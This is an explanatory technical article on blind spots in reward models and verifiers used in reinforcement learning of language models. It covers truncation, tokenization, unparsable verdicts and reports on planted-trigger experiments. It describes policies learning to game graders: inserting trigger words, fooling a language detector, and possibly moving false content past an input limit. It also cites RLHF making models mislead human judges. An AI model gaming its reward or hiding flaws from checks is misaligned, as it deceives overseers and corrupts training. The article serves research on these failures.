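# Blind spots of reward models: truncation, tokenization, unfamiliar languages and unreadable formats

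## How a response becomes a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its many attempts at a task and making the better-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to improve language models that have already learned to predict text. The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. An automatic grader gives each response a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the policy.

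A training run produces far more responses than anyone could read, so the grader's score stands in for a human opinion. The grader's input differs from what a person would see on a screen, because software first converts the response, wraps it in markers, splits it into numbered units and may cut off the end. After these steps, two responses of very different quality can look the same. A blind spot is a set of responses whose differences in quality are missing from the grader's scores, or are reflected wrongly in a consistent way.

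A grader can reward a bad response (a false positive) or withhold reward from a good one (a false negative). Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of such errors in *Checking the Checkers*. They point out that the training algorithm most of those studies use amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

### Three kinds of grader

Ding, in *Reward Loop*, the documentation of an open-source training library called verl, divides graders into three kinds and describes how to combine them.

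The simplest scoring method is a rule-based verifier, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. For code, the verifier runs the response against a set of tests. Verifiers suit mathematics and programming because, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, answers in these fields can be checked deterministically. They need little compute, and researchers widely assumed they would be hard for a policy to game.

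A reward model, also called a classifier, is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. Developers train it on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one labeled. The number is therefore mainly useful for comparing responses. A response that scores 3.1 ranks above one that scores 2.7, but neither score measures correctness.

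A judge is a language model that writes its assessment as text, including a score or verdict. The most common kind, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), is a language model prompted to grade. Judges can assess responses that have no single reference answer, such as an essay or medical advice, and they often work from a rubric, a list of criteria. They can also reason before deciding, but this takes a lot of compute. In *RLBFF* (2025), graders that reasoned step by step ran about a hundred times slower than those that output a number directly. The researchers trained a reasoning grader only on the data mixture that had worked best for the fast graders.

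### One response through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt asks for 3/4 minus 1/4. The policy writes two lines of working and ends with one half, written as a fraction in the typesetting language LaTeX inside a `\boxed{}` command. This command is a common way to mark the final answer in mathematical training.

The policy produces a list of numbers, each standing for a token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The list ends at a special end marker or at the generation limit, the maximum number of tokens the policy may write. When the grader is a reward model, the code in *grpo_trainer.py*, from Hugging Face's training library TRL, turns the numbers back into text and drops special tokens such as the end marker. It then places the prompt and response in the reward model's chat template, which uses fixed markers to tell the model which text is the prompt and which is the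 response. The reward model's own tokenizer, the program that turns text into numbered tokens, converts the result into a new list. The reward model processes this list, and the code takes the first number of its output as the reward.

Every grader has an input limit, the maximum number of tokens it can read, and a library may discard any text beyond it. TRL's code does not request this truncation at this step. The template component of twinkle-kit, another training library, has settings for a maximum length and for how to handle text that exceeds it (the truncation strategy).

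Decoding also loses information, because different token sequences can produce the same text. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the example of "hello", which a policy may generate as one token or as "he" followed by "llo". The reward model receives its own tokenizer's version in either case, while the training update should use the tokens the policy generated. This loss is harmless for grading, since a human reader would see the same word.

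A judge needs more steps. In Ding's example, a function pastes the question and the response into a grading prompt, the judge writes up to 4,096 tokens, and a parser takes the last paragraph and tries to convert it into a whole number. If the conversion fails, the score is 0. The response would therefore get 0 if the judge ended with "Score: 7" instead of a bare "7", and would almost always get 0 if the judge ran out of tokens before reaching its verdict. *RLBFF* avoids parsing by using as its reward the difference between the log-probabilities that the grader assigns to "Yes" and "No".

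A rule-based verifier ignores most of the response. One example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a page of TRL's user guide, looks for the first box in the text, compares its contents with the reference character by character, and treats a missing box as an empty answer. Its search pattern stops at the first closing brace, so from a boxed `\frac{1}{2}` it extracts only `\frac{1`, finds no match, and gives the correct answer a score of 0. This is a short teaching example, and fuller verifiers normalise the notation before comparing.

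### From score to training update

The raw reward does not reach the policy directly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in their DeepSeekMath paper, has the policy write a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. It then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

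The advantage of response $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes a response's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the first response has an advantage of 1.5 and the others have −0.5 each. The formula gives the first response this advantage whether or not it deserved its 1. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this is true no matter how many of the responses were wrong.

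Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the scale of the rewards. Reward model scores of 3.01, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.00 yield almost the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. When little else separates the responses in a group, a small but consistent grading mistake can change the policy as much as a large one. Critics also object that the division biases training according to the difficulty of the question. Hugging Face's TRL lets users turn the division off.

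### The definition of a blind spot

Let $x$ be the prompt, together with the reference answer if there is one, and $y$ the response. Let $T$ stand for everything that software does to them before scoring, and $s$ for the scorer, including any parsing of its verdict. The reward is then

$$r(x, y) = s(T(x, y))$$

If $T(x, y_1) = T(x, y_2)$, a deterministic scorer must give the two responses the same reward, however much they differ in quality. A more capable scorer would not help, because it would receive the same input for both. A judge that chooses its words partly at random, as the one in Ding's example does, may score them differently, but both scores come from the same distribution, so any difference is due to chance.

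$T$ often merges responses. This need not matter, as the two spellings of "hello" show, but it does when the merged responses differ in quality. Suppose a group of four contains one sound essay and another that begins with the same text but turns into nonsense past the grader's input limit. Both score 0.8, and the other two responses score 0.2. The first two then each get an advantage of about 0.87, so the update makes both more likely. The reward does not favour the nonsense ending over the sound one, but it does not discourage it either. Whether the policy drifts towards nonsense endings depends on how likely it is to write them.

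When a verifier checks only the boxed answer, $T$ discards all the working, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess that reach the same answer give the verifier the same input. Gupta and Joshi note that whether this is an error depends on what the designer wanted. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive.

### Removed, misjudged or unreadable

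Blind spots arise in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes the relevant text never reaches the scorer. An agent, a policy that works through a task in several rounds and often uses tools, may produce several outputs. By default, verl passes only the last one to a reward model. A mistake in an earlier output then can't affect the score unless some trace of it appears in the text the reward model receives. Fixing this requires changing $T$.

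In other cases the scorer receives the whole text and still misjudges it. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, inserted false statements into long responses and tested whether graders preferred matching versions with true statements. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, did worse when the false statement was in the middle of a response than near the beginning or end. The judge received the false statement each time, so $T$ did not cause these errors, and a better scorer could in principle make fewer of them.

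Finally, a program may be unable to interpret a response or a judge's verdict, in which case a default value, often zero, replaces the assessment. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a verifier that matches strings, which may reject the response "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Verdicts can also be unreadable. When Huang and colleagues asked three judges fine-tuned for grading to score responses one at a time, between 46.7% and 73.9% of the judges' outputs were invalid.

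Some unreadable answers technically count as removed text, because a failed extraction leaves only a fragment or an empty string. They are still worth treating separately because fixing them requires rewriting the format rules, and neither sending the grader more text nor using a better grader would help. They also tend to do the opposite kind of harm from removed text, since rule-based answer checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers.

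### A taste for the wrong thing

A grader can process two responses accurately and still give the worse one a higher score. Suppose a reward model scores flattering answers above blunt ones because the people who labelled its training data did the same. The model detects the flattery accurately but applies a faulty standard.

One way to distinguish a bad standard, such as a preference for flattery, from a blind spot is to keep the content of a response fixed and change only its form or delivery. For example, a tester can move a false statement from the middle to the end, write 0.5 as 1/2, translate the answer, or raise the input limit. If the grader then detects a fault it had missed, or accepts an answer it had rejected, a blind spot had kept it from meeting its own standard. A preference for flattery should persist through all of these changes. The two can be hard to separate, since the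 same training data may cause a reward model both to learn a bad standard and to perform poorly in some languages.

A policy can also receive undeserved reward without the grader misreading anything. The reference answer may be wrong, or the policy may gain access to the grading code and edit it.

The distinction matters because a grader that reads responses more accurately still applies the same standard. Gupta and Joshi therefore separate verifier errors from badly specified criteria, and argue that a better judge fixes only the former. They cite a study of rubric-based training on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response had not met grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Yet when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the original model's answers to the trained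 model's on 78.4% of prompts.

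## When training finds a blind spot

Some grader errors barely affect a training run, while others ruin it. The outcome depends more on whether the policy can learn to write the kind of response the grader gets wrong than on the grader's error rate.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur at one fixed rate for incorrect responses and another for correct ones, whatever the prompt or wording, so a policy can't learn to cause them. Systematic errors depend on the prompt or on a property of the response, such as its language, its length or a particular word. A policy can learn to cause or avoid these errors, so their rate can change during training. Blind spots that come from an input limit or a parser are systematic, because the same kind of response triggers them every time.

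### Random errors and the factor J

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $\tilde{r}$ be the reward the grader gives. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of incorrect responses that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of correct responses that it rejects. If the errors are random, the expected reward is, as Gupta and Joshi write it,

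$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

The factor in brackets is $J$, or Youden's index. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Wrong answers then get an average reward of 0.2 and right ones 0.9, so $J$ is the difference, 0.7. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the constant $\rho^+$ and leaves a weaker signal that still has the correct sign.

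Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for GRPO. The share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero and grows when $J$ is negative. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and randomly flipped the test suite's verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% at $J = 0.7$, 13.4% at $J = 0$ and 0.16% at $J = -0.1$. Responses cut off at the generation limit, which some developers mask, got a reward of zero here, and this may have further lowered the score at $J = -0.1$. At $J = 0.3$, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives, but 14.6% when all were false positives.

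*Rate or Fate?* predicts that random errors with a positive $J$ slow learning without changing where it ends. This is less certain than the prediction about direction, because the experiments stopped before the noisy runs had caught up. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on school mathematics with random errors stayed behind even when they wrote many more responses per prompt. Many training runs also penalise the policy for moving away from the original model, and by Rad and colleagues' own analysis, such a policy settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$. Gupta and Joshi also cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

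The distribution of errors within a group also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and sometimes inverted the test results of a whole group at once. Inverting a fifth of the groups lowered the validation score by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. Inverting a group flips the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantages are $(1 - 2p)$ times the correct ones. Errors in individual responses or tests can scramble the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, runs with these errors ended with validation scores of 0.863 and 0.852, compared with 0.883 for whole-group inversion and 0.884 for clean training, though most of these settings had only one or two runs. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each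 time a prompt came up, and they state that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

Real verifier errors appear to cluster. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) scored 24,998 groups of eight mathematical responses and found a correlation of 0.53 between the errors within a group. At that correlation, eight responses carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The errors clustered strongly for answers with square roots or intervals and hardly at all for answers with units. Some of the clustering may reflect prompt difficulty, which Xin did not separate from answer form.

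### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise correct verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check such sums exactly, the researchers could train the policy on the faulty verifier while tracking the oracle reward, which is the score from the correct verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using groups of four responses.

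The table gives the percentage of new problems that each policy solved in a single attempt after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers if the response contains `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
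| Rejects correct answers if the response lacks `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused what Egashira and colleagues call a delay, in which the oracle reward rose more slowly but ended near the clean result. For example, the marker `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, was common in responses from clean training. When the verifier rejected responses containing it, the policy first stopped using it and then learned the arithmetic as usual. Some of the OLMo runs, however, ended well below the clean result. When the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random, OLMo finished more than 13 points lower.

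An extreme version of the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so at the start it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. Policies can learn this way only if the verifier accepts correct answers in some form. If it rejects everything in one subject area, the policy gets no useful signal there.

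Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the oracle reward rose but levelled off well below the clean result. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy wrote, so almost all responses earned the same reward and the policy had little to learn from. The "Certainly" trigger also led to a plateau. The "python" trigger made the policy collapse and lose even the ability it had started with. The same patterns appeared across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

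A verifier that makes fewer errors at the start of training can still produce a worse result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximations the verifier accepted, so that it allowed only overestimates or only underestimates. The verifier then made fewer errors on the untrained policy's responses, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the policy to guess consistently high or low. Gupta and Joshi accordingly propose reporting error rates at both the start and the end of training.

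The appendix also covers errors triggered by length, which are relevant to blind spots caused by truncation. The verifier accepted wrong answers if the response's length fell within a chosen interval. In most settings, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and training was only slower. Wider intervals were easier to hit, and in some runs with them the rate rose to about 0.5 and the oracle reward levelled off. The worst intervals were near the average length that responses reached under the correct verifier. Running past an input limit may be easier for a policy than landing inside an interval, so these mild results do not show that length-related errors are generally safe.

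### A group of eight

A worked example with one group of responses shows how a trigger spreads. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to one sum. Two contain the word "python" and are wrong. Of the other six, two are right and four are wrong.

A correct verifier gives two rewards of 1 and six of 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.46. A verifier that accepts anything containing "python" gives four rewards of 1 and four of 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.53. The advantages are:

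| Responses | Correct verifier | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wrong, with "python" | −0.54 | +0.94 |
| 2 right, without "python" | +1.62 | +0.94 |
| 4 wrong, without "python" | −0.54 | −0.94 |

The update now makes the "python" responses more likely instead of less. It also discourages ordinary arithmetic. The six responses without the trigger have an average advantage of +0.18 under the correct verifier and −0.31 under the faulty one, because most attempts without the trigger fail, while the faulty verifier always rewards the trigger.

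The faulty verifier accepts two of the six wrong answers and rejects none of the right ones, so $J$ is 0.67 in this group. If the errors were random, the policy would learn steadily at this value. The right answers still get higher advantages on average than the wrong ones, but the two accepted wrong answers get the same advantage as the right ones. As the policy writes "python" more often, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls towards zero.

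The result is different if the trigger appears only in the two right answers. The faulty verifier then gives this group the same rewards as a correct verifier would, and the update makes both the trigger and the sound arithmetic more likely. The harm comes later, when all eight responses contain the trigger. All eight then earn 1, every advantage is zero, and training no longer corrects the sums the policy still gets wrong.

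### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. Suppose a trigger $t$ appears in $n$ responses, and let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the advantages that the correct verifier would give them. The conditional advantage is their average:

$$C(t) = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

In the example, $C$ is −0.54 when the trigger appears in the two wrong answers and +1.62 when it appears in the two right ones.

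Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on what policies tend to write along with the trigger word. Policies trained with the "python" trigger wrote Python-like code and an invented output instead of a normal solution, then gave the invented number as their answer. Policies trained with "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly.

To test the measure more broadly, Egashira and colleagues collected three-word phrases that appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained OLMo model's responses. They trained a separate policy for each of 30 phrases with positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with negative conditional advantage, each time accepting any response that contained the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

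| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare at the start, because they spread along with correct work. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" had almost the same negative conditional advantage, but one policy dropped "let me verify" and learned to solve the sums, while the other policy, which had "reason step by" in its prompt, ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

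A policy that never writes the trigger can't exploit it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never produced the word "python" during training, and its run looked like a clean one.

When "python" earned its undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the word. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage. That can't be right under the definition above, which uses the correct verifier and so does not depend on how often the faulty one gives a reward. A more likely reason is that a wrong answer containing "python" then earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the policy earns by doing the arithmetic once it gets more than half of its sums right.

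Using the correct verifier on one step in ten helped some runs that would otherwise have plateaued to improve after a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

A similar pattern appears with language-model judges. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus for one surface feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Such a bonus is a bad standard rather than a blind spot, but the policy still has to discover that the feature raises its reward. It did so in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps, and never did in the other two, perhaps because the feature was too rare in its responses. The researchers also measured how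 closely each feature went with good work during the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio, where values above 1 mean that the feature is more common in successful responses. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began exploiting the bonus for certain words (odds ratio 1.09) at step 116, for a particular format (0.86) at step 301 and for self-praise (0.53) at step 478. This order fits the arithmetic results, though six runs are few.

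### Leaky tests that training did not exploit

Egashira and colleagues chose their own triggers, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a real test suite and preregistered the main analyses. The suite, MBPP, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and about a hundred extra tests per problem in the other. Each set had five seeds and ran for 400 steps in groups of eight.

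The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the two sets of policies ended only 0.20 points apart on problems outside the training set (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in two other model families either. Runs of 800 steps in those families also showed no growth, though for one family the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

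The raw count overstates the errors. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged about 48% of them wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. Failures were much more common on problems where the untrained model's outputs had already revealed weak tests. On those problems, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

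Model size and training length are unlikely to fully explain why training amplified "python" but not these errors, since Qwen3-1.7B collapsed in a run of similar length. How widely each error applies probably matters more. "Python" earned a reward on every prompt, so updates from thousands of different sums all reinforced the same habit. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests is usually useless on the next problem. Even within the largest persistent loophole, the 55 genuinely wrong programs that Zhang identified were all different, so the policy had no single feature to learn.

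The alternatives within each group also differed. "Python" was rewarded every time, while honest arithmetic often failed. The wrong programs in Zhang's study were mostly honest attempts that the tests failed to catch. When one appeared in the same group as a correct program, both got the same advantage, so training did not favour the wrong one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, none of the passing programs also passed the extra tests, so training rewarded only wrong code. But the untrained models were already making the same mistakes. On 9 of 11 persistent loopholes, their accepted wrong programs produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained policies' did. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing mistakes and did not teach the policy new ones, but limits this finding to small models and short problems.

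Other natural errors have done more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy trained against a judge collapsed into producing stock openers such as "Thought Process:". In another case, a rule-based logic checker tested only the predicted labels, and its reward began to diverge from the true score at about step 250. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the real tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that predicted their results, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. They did not establish whether the policy was exploiting anything or, if so, what.

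Errors that a policy can't trigger may still harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Rad and colleagues' analysis does not cover errors that depend on the response, and Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent theory that does. The experiments also rely heavily on Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the survey's 46 studies that trained a policy. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn one exploit that Qwen models of similar size learned.

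## Text the grader never receives

Software can cut off the beginning or end of a response before the grader reads it. It can also discard long examples from the reward model's training data, so the model may later have to score long responses without having learned from any. And it can omit the documents a response is about, so the grader has the full response but nothing to check it against. Missing documents have caused the best-documented problems in training, while the argument that cutting responses causes problems is mostly mathematical.

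### What the libraries do by default

According to verl's *Config Explanation*, updated in October 2026, verl stops with an error when a prompt exceeds the maximum length, which is 512 tokens in the sample configuration. Users can instead have verl cut the beginning, end or middle of the prompt. In an earlier version of the page, verl recommended cutting the beginning for large datasets, because filtering out long prompts takes time. These settings all apply to the policy's prompt. The reward model has its own maximum length, which verl leaves unset.

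When TRL trains a reward model, it drops the whole preference pair if either sequence exceeds a maximum length, which is 1,024 tokens by default according to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*. This avoids training on fragments, but the model gets no examples of what makes a long response good. TRL's scoring code does not turn on truncation, so such a model would later receive a 3,000-token response in full and score it by extrapolating from short examples.

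Other libraries truncate the text, but they differ in which part they remove. By default, torchtune, a library from the PyTorch project, removes the end, according to PyTorch's *truncate*. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, documents software that shortens the prompt first, then the end of the response, and skips the example if it is still too long. The batching function in the reward trainer of EasyDeL, a smaller library, removes the beginning by default. Argilla's distilabel, a tool for building datasets, can score responses with a reward model and truncates only if the user turns truncation on.

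In TRL and distilabel, a response loses text during scoring only if someone changes a setting or writes custom code. Custom code caused the loss in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested language models on Indian financial regulation. Caps of 300 and 500 characters had shortened some of the answers and reference answers that the judge received. When the researchers removed the caps and had the judge reassess the 449 affected items, it changed 52 verdicts, rejecting 33 answers it had accepted and accepting 19 it had rejected. If the new verdicts are right, the caps had caused more false positives than false negatives. The judge was not being used to train a policy, so training could not reinforce these errors.

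Cutting off the end of a text can also disrupt the scoring of what remains. A reward model often computes its score from its internal state at the end-of-sequence token, as RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model whose tokenizer cut off the last tokens and failed to add the end-of-sequence token, although the code was set to add it. Without that token, the software can't locate the position where it should read the score. The maintainers of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, responded by turning off truncation in their tool. They changed the padding at the same time, so the effect of truncation alone is unknown.

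PyTorch's truncation function can overwrite the last remaining token with an end marker, so that the reward model still has a position where the score is read. But the truncated text then looks like a response that the policy ended there.

### Why hidden text drifts

Suppose the grader receives the first $L$ tokens of a response that has $n$ tokens, with $n > L$. The reward then depends only on the prompt $x$ and the visible prefix, $y_1$ to $y_L$. A basic policy-gradient update changes the policy's parameters $\theta$, on average, in the direction

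$$\mathbb{E}\left[A \sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $A$ is the response's advantage, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the policy assigns to token $y_t$ given all the text before it.

Now take a hidden token, at a position $t > L$. Once the policy has written the visible prefix, its choice of hidden token can't change $A$. The other responses in the group don't depend on that choice either. In one algorithm that Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes, the advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward of the other responses. GRPO's mean and standard deviation do include the response itself, but only through its reward, which the prefix has already settled. So $A$ is a constant when we average over the possible tokens $v$ at that position:

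$$A \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = A\, \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = A\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The expected update from each hidden token is therefore zero, however good or bad the hidden text is.

For example, after a prefix with an advantage of 0.87, the policy writes a true conclusion 70% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. When it writes the true conclusion, the update raises that conclusion's log-odds by an amount proportional to 0.87 × 0.3, or 0.261. When it writes the false one, the update lowers the same log-odds by an amount proportional to 0.87 × 0.7, or 0.609. The larger change happens less often, and the two cancel on average because 0.7 × 0.261 equals 0.3 × 0.609.

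Even when the average push on the hidden text is zero, the text can drift, because each update uses only a few samples, which push it one way or the other. The same parameters also produce the visible text. If training makes the policy more careful in the first 2,000 tokens, the care may carry over to the rest, and a bad habit may carry over just as easily. A penalty for moving away from the original model would hold the hidden text in place, but verl leaves both of its versions of this penalty off by default. Many algorithms also clip large updates. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, so the pushes then cancel only approximately.

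### When hiding text pays

The derivation takes the visible prefix as given, but the policy also writes the prefix, and rewards do shape it. Suppose a grader deducts points for a false figure. A prefix without one scores higher whether the policy has left the figure out or only moved it past the cut. If the policy can't easily get the figure right, moving it may be easier to learn. The update makes clean prefixes more likely, and some of those prefixes lead to a flaw past the cut, so this can happen without rewarding any hidden token.

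A length bonus applies even to tokens the grader never receives. If a program adds 0.1 to the reward for every 1,000 tokens in the whole response, but the grader reads only the first $L$, then another 1,000 tokens past $L$ add 0.1 whether they contain repetition or sound analysis. The policy learns to write more, but it gets no signal about what to write past $L$.

Length can also enter through the training algorithm. In its original form, GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's number of tokens. With the prefix fixed, the expected update from the hidden tokens is then no longer zero but

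$$A\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

A positive advantage pushes $1/n$ up, which shortens the hidden part, while a negative advantage pushes $1/n$ down, which lengthens it. Dividing by $n$ also weakens the penalty on the visible text, so if a low-scoring response is twice as long, each of its visible tokens gets half the push. The quality of the hidden part still has no effect, except where better text happens to be longer or shorter.

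Cutting the beginning creates a more direct incentive, because the policy writes the hidden text first and those early tokens influence everything after them. Their gradient is therefore generally not zero. Training reinforces whatever opening makes the last $L$ tokens score well, even if the opening is useless to a reader. The policy can also push a bad passage out of the grader's input by writing more after it. Since the prompt comes before the response, a cut from the left removes the prompt first, so the grader may score an answer without the question.

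Training can also have the opposite effect and shrink the hidden part when the cut removes the end. A reward model may give a low score to a text that stops mid-sentence, so the policy gets a higher score by finishing before the limit. Adding an end marker wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since the last sentence would still be incomplete.

### A 3,000-token response and a 2,000-token limit

Suppose the policy writes four reports of 3,000 tokens each. One is sound, and the other three each contain the same false figure in a different place. The grader gives 0.8 to a text without the figure and 0.5 to a text with it. If the grader receives all 3,000 tokens of each report, the rewards are 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and GRPO favours the sound report. The table shows the advantages for this case and for two ways of enforcing a 2,000-token limit on the response.

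| Report | Whole text | First 2,000 tokens | Last 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false figure | +1.50 | +0.87 | +0.87 |
| False figure at token 500 | −0.50 | −0.87 | +0.87 |
| False figure at token 1,200 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| False figure at token 2,500 | −0.50 | +0.87 | −0.87 |

When the grader receives only the first 2,000 tokens of each report, it misses a wrong figure at token 2,500. The update therefore favours both that report and the sound one over reports with the mistake before the cutoff. To move a wrong figure at token 1,200 past the cutoff, the policy would have to put just over 800 tokens of other text in front of it.

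When the grader receives only the last 2,000 tokens of a 3,000-token response, the figure at token 500 doesn't lower the score. The figure at token 1,200 is also much easier to hide, because the policy can add 200 tokens at the end without changing that passage.

In practice, the limit often applies to the prompt and response together. If the prompt were 400 tokens long, cutting from the right would leave 1,600 tokens of the response, so the figure would not have to move as far to be cut off. Cutting from the left would remove the whole prompt and the first 1,000 tokens of the response.

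No published training run seems to show a policy learning to move bad content past a grader's input limit. The closest case is from Egashira and colleagues, who planted errors that made a verifier accept wrong answers of certain lengths, but that verifier received the full text. This behavior may be uncommon, because a policy can learn it only if it often writes past the limit and makes mistakes sometimes early and sometimes late. It would also be hard to notice, because it can't be detected from the training reward. Finding it would require reading the ends of long responses or scoring the full responses with a grader that has a higher limit.

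### A grader without the story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more persuasive but not more accurate. One task used QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy, initialized from Llama-2-7B, had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other on human judgments of similar arguments.

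Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. After the policy was trained with the general reward model, they accepted 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, they accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after.

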